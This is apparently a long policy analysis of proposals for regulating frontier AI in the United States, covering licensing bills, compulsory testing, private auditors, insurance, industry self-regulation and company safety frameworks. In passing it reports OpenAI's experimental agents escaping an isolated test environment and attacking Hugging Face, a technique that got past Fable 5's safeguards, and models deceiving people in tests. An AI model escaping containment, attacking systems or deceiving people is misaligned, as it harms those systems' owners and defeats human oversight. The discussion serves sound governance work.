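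Altman later changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous." Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, took up the idea in a September post, calling for "a federal agency like we have for nuclear power and airplanes." According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in June, modelled on the FAA, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

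### New powers or a new agency

Advocates of a new agency argue that no existing body sees the whole risk. A single model might help someone hack a power grid, make a pathogen and evade export controls, and different US agencies deal with those dangers. If each agency hired its own testers, they would compete for the same few experts.

House Speaker Mike Johnson doubts that the government can acquire this expertise. In an interview quoted in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, he said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the models. But members of Congress also know little about heart drugs, so they leave decisions about those drugs to the FDA's doctors and statisticians.

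The remaining argument is that no US official has clear power to stop an American model before it goes on sale at home. This is the most important gap, but Congress could fill it by giving that power to an existing agency. The Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would do roughly that. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would put the Energy Department in charge instead. The department would have 90 days to set up compulsory testing, and companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

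An existing department could start sooner than a new agency, but it would bring its current priorities to the job. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation. The Commerce Department would have a similar conflict, since its main job is to help American business grow.

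### One model's path through a licensing system

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 10^26 FLOP over 100 days. It would first notify the agency, describing the training run, the data centre and its plans for protecting the weights. The agency could check the declared figures against the number of chips in use. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run needs about 29,000 chips (29,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 10^26). An inspector who found 58,000 chips at work would know that the declared run accounted for only half of them.

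The agency would then test the model at set points, perhaps after 10^25 FLOP, on day ten, and again on day 30. Stopping a dangerous model is easier at this stage, before there is a finished model to sell or steal. But early tests can miss dangers because developers add many skills later, when they train the model to use tools and work through long tasks.

After training, the company would submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is acceptably safe for a particular use. If the model can't help a novice make a pathogen, test results showing this might be enough. If it can, the company would have to show that its safeguards hold and that nobody can steal the weights.

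The agency could then decide separately whether the company may use the model internally, offer it to selected customers, sell it to everyone or publish its weights. Publishing the weights would need the most evidence, because the agency could never reverse it. If the weights stayed private, the agency would keep monitoring incidents and could order the company to withdraw the model. That power would matter even after careful tests, since the technique that got past Fable 5's safeguards became known only after the model's release.

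Many proposals would require approval only at release, which is too late for some risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on experimental models that the company was not trying to sell. A company can also use an unreleased model for months to help build the next one, or have it stolen. To cover these dangers, a licensing system would also have to require approval before internal use.

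Khanna has proposed something similar. He would require certification of a system's containment, including kill switches and human permission before the system rewrites itself. Officials would therefore examine the test environment, where OpenAI's precautions failed. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Khanna's planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, would also ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Common Dreams reports that independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and answer to the new agency.

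Each added checkpoint would delay a model's release. If the agency took 30 days at each of three stages, a model would reach the market 90 days later. American developers would all face the same delay, so none would fall behind another. But with time horizons doubling every four months, a foreign competitor outside the system could multiply its models' time horizon by about 1.7 in those 90 days (2^0.75).

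### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious licensing bill in Congress in September 2026, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Casar says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." Their bill would pause advanced AI development, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to license it, and permanently ban superintelligence.

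The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the new secretary would adjust every year. According to The Standard, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. The EU uses the same threshold to decide which developers must test their models and report incidents, rather than which must stop work. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The ban on fine-tuning could also keep a developer from retraining an older model to fix a safety flaw.

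According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start immediately and end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The plans would let officials intervene in a company's internal work before a model had any customers.

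The length of the pause is hard to predict, but two years is plausible. The consumer bureau took a year to open and almost 18 months to get a director, and federal rules often take more than a year to write. Amodei estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months, so a two-year pause could erase that lead.

The "fully staffed" requirement also gives politicians a way to control how long the pause lasts. Senators who wanted a longer pause could refuse to confirm a secretary. A president who disliked the pause could hire quickly, issue weak rules and end it. Still, one clear advantage of the sponsors' design is that AI companies would want the department to open as soon as possible.

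The permanent ban depends on a definition that has already changed. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," which might have included models already on sale. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' later announcement, has a narrower definition: AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains." A system able to destroy or disempower humanity would also count, however narrow its other abilities.

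Someone would still have to decide what counts as a domain and whether to compare the AI with an average person or an expert. The bill also bans systems with certain warning signs, such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Today's models can already deceive people in tests, so an official who applied the deception standard literally could ban most of them.

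Individuals who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as forced dissolution. Companies would find these penalties much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's fine of $1 million per violation. But if dissolution were the only serious penalty, a court might hesitate to impose it on a company that millions of people relied on.

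Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach."

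### What could pass after the elections

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Parekh, but the bill is still unlikely to become law. Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends early that month, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that they want the bill to be a top priority for a Democratic Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original backers, wants the party to take up a pause and a ban on its first day in power.

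President Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing, and in September he told the United Nations that he wanted to encourage superintelligence. He would almost certainly veto this bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which would require many Republicans to vote for a pause that their president opposed.

A narrower law has a better chance of passing. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both have sponsors from each party. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their advanced systems. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Trump has said he favours kill switches, and that Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar hoped to make progress on a bill requiring developers to test models with government experts.

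### Compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI wants the government to test its most capable models, but not to decide whether it may release them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress first make CAISI a permanent institution, with more money, flexible hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the law would replace today's voluntary tests with a compulsory evaluation of each of the most capable models before its public release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain what it had done about them, but it could release the model anyway.

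Publishing a warning would put some pressure on a developer. If CAISI warned that a model could help attackers shut down hospitals and the developer released it unchanged, victims could use the warning as evidence of negligence. Like other lawsuits, theirs would put the least pressure on developers to prevent the largest disasters.

The blueprint also sets a deadline for CAISI. If officials miss it because they lack staff or equipment, the developer may release the model without penalty. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, development stops until the government is ready. A company that opposed oversight would therefore benefit under OpenAI's blueprint if Congress underfunded CAISI, but under the bill it would have a reason to lobby for a larger budget.

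OpenAI's plan is weaker on models that a company uses internally. The compulsory evaluations apply before public release, and the reporting duty covers incidents involving "deployed models." A company could argue that this wording excludes an attack by experimental agents, like the one on Hugging Face six weeks later. The blueprint calls for periodic outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, but an assessor who visits every few months could easily miss an attack that lasts a week.

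In comments included in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Kicking the Tires*, liked the plan because it stopped short of licensing. Ball thought the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system was to have a civilian agency do it, mostly in the open, and that the classified process in Trump's order could become one in practice. Officials suspended Fable 5 ten days after the order, which partly supported his concern, although they used export controls rather than the new testing process.

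The blueprint would also override state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI says this should happen once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, but Congress could pass the law years before CAISI can carry it out. A later OpenAI policy statement went further, calling for mandatory national rules and for governments to agree on "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop." Enforcing those limits would require authority that the June blueprint did not give CAISI.

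### What medicines and aircraft can teach

American drug law has tried both allowing and forbidding sales when the regulator misses its deadline. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States.

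In 1962, Congress changed the law so that companies could sell a drug only after the FDA had approved it. OpenAI's plan resembles the older law, which let companies sell a drug unless the FDA objected, but the plan includes no power to object. A tester as stubborn as Kelsey could publish her doubts but could not stop the release.

Waiting for approval could also do harm. By the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a drug, and patients with AIDS protested that they would die waiting. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency had to work to deadlines. The usual review time roughly halved over the next decade. But a 2008 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later. A deadline for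 AI tests might also encourage reviewers to rush.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments followed by a licensing decision that depends on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed molecule, but an AI product is hard to define when developers keep updating it and customers connect it to new tools. Several companies may share responsibility for the finished system. The harms can also spread beyond the user, and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst of them.

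If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. They can apply this figure to future patients because nobody is trying to make the drug cause liver failure. If 3,000 attempts to misuse an AI model all fail, researchers learn much less about future risk, because attackers will keep looking for a request that works and then share it.

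Carpenter and Ezell do not think this rules out approval for AI. They expect that governments can learn from milder forms of regulation and that better tests will solve some of these problems. The FDA's history supports their view, since the agency did not have today's clinical trials when it began approving drugs. Officials and researchers developed the standards for those trials over decades, partly because companies needed evidence that the agency would accept.

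Aviation is a closer match in one respect, because regulators approve both the aircraft and the airline that flies it. The Sanders and Casar bill would similarly require a charter for the company and approval for the system. But the FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX, an update of an existing design. An AI agency that slow would finish reviewing a model long after its developer had replaced it.

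### Did the nuclear regulator stop nuclear power?

Opponents of licensing often point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975. Until 2023, no American reactor had gone from its first application to commercial operation under the NRC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the commission ordered expensive changes to plants already under construction. More recently, NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing and defending its application for one design.

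But the decline began earlier, so the commission can't have caused all of it. None of the reactors that American utilities ordered between 1974 and 2007 entered service. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973–74 oil crisis, and high interest rates made long construction projects much more expensive. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which did not need the NRC's approval.

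Engineering problems mattered as well. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled over a longer period, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. From 2012 the NRC licensed 14 large new reactors, but utilities have finished only two. Those two took about seven years longer than planned and together cost more than $30 billion.

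Good evidence supports the more modest claim that the NRC made reactors slower and more expensive to build. This partly supports Winter and Bullock's argument that excessive regulation caused deaths from air pollution, but falling demand would have kept many reactors from being built anyway. ProPublica reports that other countries regard the NRC as the gold standard for safety and often follow its rules.

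AI companies are in a stronger position than the utilities were, with fast-growing demand and plenty of investors, so a 90-day review is unlikely to end their industry. Repeated delay is the more relevant danger. People blame regulators for accidents but seldom for useful products that never appear, so regulators tend to ask for one more study. Congress could counter this by making the agency publish its review times and estimate the benefits the public loses when it refuses a model.

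### Testing without an agreed test

There is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe, so a licensing agency would make mistakes. Suppose five of every 100 models are dangerous, and the agency's tests catch 80% of those but wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, the agency would stop four dangerous ones and miss one. It would also stop nine or ten safe models, so about 70% of its refusals would be wrong.

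Those mistakes might still be worth making. If each mistaken refusal costs $5 billion, the agency would impose about $48 billion in costs for every 100 models. Stopping four dangerous models would be worth that if each would have caused more than about $12 billion in damage. A model that could disable a national power grid would easily exceed that amount, while one that made fraud a little cheaper might not. This favours licensing for the few dangers that could be catastrophic and ordinary law for the rest.

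The agency could also base licenses on precautions that officials already know how to inspect. They can check whether a company has secured its model's weights, tested its kill switch and cut its test environment off from the internet, even if they can't yet measure how the model would behave outside that environment.

### Staff, capture and political control

To help CAISI hire, OpenAI's blueprint would give it the flexible pay rules that the government used to staff its semiconductor programme and let company researchers serve for limited periods. Fees could pay for this, as they do at the FDA. A fee of 0.1% on the $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 would raise $725 million, more than 70 times what Congress allotted to CAISI that year.

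Fees and temporary staff also increase the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. The FAA lacked the staff and some of the expertise to certify the safety of the Boeing 737 MAX itself, so it let Boeing employees do much of the work. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people, and a House committee later found that conflicts of interest had weakened the FAA's oversight. AI companies have an even larger knowledge advantage over regulators, and an official who hopes to work for one of them may not want to refuse its model.

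Licensing can also protect established companies from new competitors. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and approved none. The board based its decisions on whether the public needed another airline, so existing airlines could argue that it did not. An AI law could let the agency consider only safety. It could also bar officials from joining AI companies for some years after they leave the agency, and have a separate body investigate accidents, as the United States does in aviation.

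A president can weaken an agency even if it resists capture by industry. Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025. His orders that year subjected the commission's rules to White House review and shortened its licensing deadlines, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*, which opposes the changes. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would be more vulnerable to presidential pressure, because the president can fire a cabinet secretary at any time.

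But the president already has considerable power over AI companies. During the Fable 5 suspension, Representative Trahan complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model," quoted in Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Fixed criteria and a quick appeal would give companies some protection against a president who refuses models unfairly, but they would do less to stop one who approves everything. A company that loses its licence can sue, but people who fear a dangerous model may not be able to show a court that its approval has harmed them.

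### Companies that move abroad

An AI company could respond to licensing by moving its training to another country, but its data centres would be hard to move because they take years to build and depend on chips whose export the United States controls. The company would also still want American customers. The FDA requires approval for any drug sold in the United States, wherever it is made, and an AI agency could do the same for models.

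A national agency would not stop a foreign developer that didn't need the American market. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model that the agency would have refused, Americans could download it however strict the law was. The Sanders and Casar bill therefore directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Licensing at home would still reduce the danger from the leading American developers, whose models are usually the first to acquire new capabilities. The time this gained would depend on how far behind the unlicensed developers were.

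## Private auditors and supervised self-regulation

A national agency would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can test frontier models. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think governments should leave most of this work to private regulators and supervise them. They introduced the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

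Hadfield and Clark object that current rules tell companies to assess their risks without defining how to measure them or how much risk is acceptable. Governments expect industry standards bodies to supply the details, but engineers employed by the industry do much of that work. This was fine for steam boilers on riverboats, because everyone agreed that the goal was to prevent explosions. People disagree about what makes an AI system fair, so Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to settle such questions.

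### How a regulatory market would work

For example, to address the danger that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the government would first set an outcome, such as high confidence that people using the latest methods of attacking the model can't get this kind of help from it. A group of experts would then license testing companies whose methods met that standard. After a fixed date, every frontier developer, including those that publish their models' weights, would have to hire one of the licensed companies.

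The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because the government would keep checking their results and could suspend or revoke their licences. The government could also limit each regulator's market share, so that developers always had an alternative. A private regulator would have more power than an ordinary auditor, since it could impose requirements on its clients and collect fines.

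A developer could choose a private regulator licensed in several countries and deal with one set of methods, even if each country set its own targets. Governments would not have to agree on common rules, which can take a long time. Hadfield and Clark point to an effort to harmonise medical-device rules that began in 1992 and failed after 20 years.

The system depends on whether governments can tell a good private regulator from a bad one. For self-driving cars, they can count crashes, but regulators meant to prevent rare disasters are much harder to judge by results. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record, and the lax one has an 82% chance. The government would therefore have to examine their methods directly, which would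 take some of the same scarce experts, though fewer than an agency would need to test every model itself.

Hadfield now stresses the limits of private governance. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, she and Andrew Freedman argue that it can't perform some functions of government. Freedman works for Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned a version of the idea into model legislation.

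*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several American versions. The Frontier Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five approved organisations, whose findings can help a company defend itself in court.

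### California's two laws

California has adopted a weaker version. On September 9, 2026, the governor signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for expert AI auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. The table summarises the signed texts, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

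| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Independent verification organisation (IVO) | Registered AI auditor |
| Deadline | Agency must set criteria by January 1, 2028 | Registry must open by January 1, 2029 |
| What applicants provide | Evidence of expertise, independence and sound methods | Business details, the standards they use and the basis for any claims of accuracy |
| What they check | Risks from an AI system or model | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
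| Who must take part | Nobody | Anyone who sells or conducts such audits |
| What a developer gains | Evidence it can use in court | A signed report on its controls and their weaknesses |

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, but the court can still find that the developer was careless. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The final law gives victims more protection against a lenient auditor but gives developers less reason to seek an audit. Making audits compulsory, as Illinois will from 2028, may create more demand for them.

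AB 1405 has some useful rules on auditor independence. Auditors cannot review systems they helped design, or assign staff who worked on the same subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. They must also disclose any important evidence they could not obtain. But an individual auditor can accept a job with the developer the day after the audit ends. The auditor gives its report to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

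Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813, which he wrote, as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. The agency then has another year to set its criteria. That deadline falls almost 16 months after the governor signed the law, and at the recent rate, time horizons would grow about 16-fold in that time. However, the law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly.

Under both laws, the developer can choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but the auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year.

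### What went wrong with credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to judge how likely investors were to get their money back. Banks wanted the top rating, AAA, because many investors would buy only highly rated securities. Kalkar and colleagues explain that if one agency refused a bank, the bank could go to another. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

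Shopping around for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 20% chance of mistaking a bad security for a good one. A bank that tries all three and uses the best result has a 49% chance of getting a good rating for a bad security (1 − 0.8^3). An AI developer that quietly tried three auditors would gain the same advantage. In practice, the agencies would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the figure, but their desire for repeat business would raise it.

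The market for auditing frontier models could be even worse because there are so few developers. An auditor with four equally large clients could lose a quarter of its income by failing one of them.

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors still find those audits useful. But the system needed reform after the energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts, collapsed in 2001. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had earned $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. In 2002, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to inspect audits. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly stop AI auditors from selling advice to the companies they evaluate.

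### Random assignment, public money and liability

Kalkar and colleagues, who all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, would also stop developers from choosing their auditors. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would choose among qualified auditors by rotation or competition. The auditor's pay would not depend on its findings. The auditor could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

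Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a similar approach in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

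This is good evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors, but the economists changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much random assignment achieved by itself. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgment that a model is safe. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues describe today's pool as small and closely connected to the AI companies. If only two organisations could test for bioweapon risks, a developer could learn to prepare for both.

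Politics may be a bigger obstacle. In 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to securities. Congress replaced the proposal with a study in the final law, and issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

Taxpayers could pay for AI audits instead, as they do for testing by AISI and CAISI. Auditors would then depend on legislators for money rather than on developers, but CAISI's small budget shows that legislators may provide too little. A compulsory fee is more dependable if the law prevents legislators from spending it on something else.

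Letting victims sue careless auditors would give auditors a financial reason to fail a dangerous model, although lawsuits can take years. In 2015, seven years after the financial crisis, the rating agency S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion over its mortgage ratings. A small AI auditor could not pay anything close to the cost of a major disaster, so it would have the same weak incentive as a developer with limited assets.

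A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have protected licensed auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, because good auditors might otherwise refuse the work. But this draft would have protected even very careless auditors, so the main deterrent to carelessness would have been the threat of losing their licences.

### Insurance as a private check

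AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has good reason to inspect the developer and charge more for poor safety. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, similarly inspected the boilers it insured.

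Insurers can set sensible prices for boiler explosions because they have many past accidents to study, but they have no such record for AI disasters. An insurer covering a $1 billion disaster with a one-in-10,000 chance each year needs to charge $100,000 a year to cover its expected losses. But even ten models each running for ten years without a disaster would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual chance per model as high as 3% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), which would require a premium of $30 million a year.

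Claims may also arrive all at once. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim every year, should expect to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. But if a flaw in one widely used model causes all the claims together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year.

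Insurers cap how much they will pay, so they have little reason to care how far a disaster exceeds the cap. Compulsory insurance would therefore work best against fraud and moderately large cyberattacks.

### An industry body under a public agency

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency. The US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which it inspects and can fine or expel. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

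In October 2026, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, listed self-regulation among the priorities for the White House's Super Intelligence Force. In *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Daws (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the force, may allow leading AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this kind of arrangement well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

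Compulsory membership would make a large difference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern models after training, concludes that voluntary standards bind only the companies that sign up. It also argues that companies cannot provide credible independent certification if they alone set the standards.

Even a body that firms must join can miss serious wrongdoing. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran the fraud through an investment-advice business outside FINRA's authority. An AI body that could inspect products but not internal experiments could miss wrongdoing in those experiments for the same reason.

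The nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, regularly inspect and grade each plant. INPO keeps the grades confidential but shares them with utility executives, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs.

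INPO's criticism can have serious consequences. In 1988, it condemned Philadelphia Electric's management, and the company's top executives soon left. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already shut one of the company's plants after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism was harder to ignore because a public regulator was keeping the plant closed.

AI companies could probably create their own version of INPO faster than Congress could create an agency, since they already employ the experts. Getting them to share information would be harder. Most nuclear utilities in 1979 served separate regions, so they could help one another without losing customers. They also feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival's accident might help them. Their organization would also have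 only a handful of members, who could easily block rules they disliked.

The larger problem is that an AI industry body would have no strong public regulator to back it until Congress gave some agency powers like those the SEC has over brokers or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors.

### Risks shared across the industry

Auditors and insurers usually examine one company at a time. Before 2008, bank supervisors did much the same, and many failed to see the danger of so many banks depending on the same mortgages. They later added macro-prudential rules, which deal with risks that build up across the financial system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper from a July machine-learning conference, applies this approach to the models that AI companies use internally.

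Companies and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse. Its staff would send each report to specialists who had already planned a response, such as cutting a model off from the network. If someone found a way around one company's safeguards, the clearinghouse could warn other companies with similar systems.

Mehta would also give each model three scores. One estimates how much damage the model could do as C × A × R, where C is the effective compute used to train it, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R range from zero to one, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models so far. A model with 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score 10^25.

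Another score counts hours of adversarial testing, giving more weight to independent testers with better access. Mehta provisionally counts 1,000 hours of testing by people who can only send the model questions the same as 200 hours by equally independent people with full access to its weights. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor scores would lead to tighter network isolation, more audits or slower deployment, much as banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. Requirements would also become stricter across the industry when capabilities rose unusually fast.

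The damage score could be misleading in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI believed its agents were in an isolated environment, so their reach would have looked close to zero until they escaped. Mehta would set a small minimum reach for powerful models, but someone would have to choose that minimum with little evidence.

Another problem is that each model's autonomy is measured against that of the most autonomous model. If every model became twice as autonomous, no score would rise, even though the whole industry had become riskier. Mehta would also track dangerous-capability tests and agent benchmarks, which might reveal the increase.

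The proposal would start as a voluntary pilot because no US agency currently has a mandate to require these reports. Companies may be least willing to accept stricter limits when capabilities are rising fastest, because they then have the most to gain by moving quickly. Bank regulators have also been reluctant to tighten rules during good times. In 2016, the Federal Reserve adopted a policy for requiring large banks to hold extra capital when risks build up, but it had never used it by the end of 2025.

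## What AI companies can commit themselves to do

AI companies can accept limits before regulators impose them. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). California already makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, and New York soon will. But companies still write the frameworks themselves, so it matters how precise the promises are and whether companies keep them when that becomes expensive.

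### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has two levels. A "High" model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

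OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a level. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the results are unclear, experts can investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then uses the evidence to judge whether the model has reached the level and whether the planned safeguards are good enough.

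The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and doesn't have to wait for the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

One clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to publicly admit the change, remain more careful than the competitor, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is partly reasonable, because strict safeguards at one company protect fewer people when attackers can use another company's model. But the clause also gives the least careful company some influence over everyone else's standards.

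Other companies use their own scales. Google DeepMind (2025) sets "critical capability levels" and added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. The same model could therefore reach a critical level at one company and not at another.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that OpenAI had not specified them when it published this version in April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

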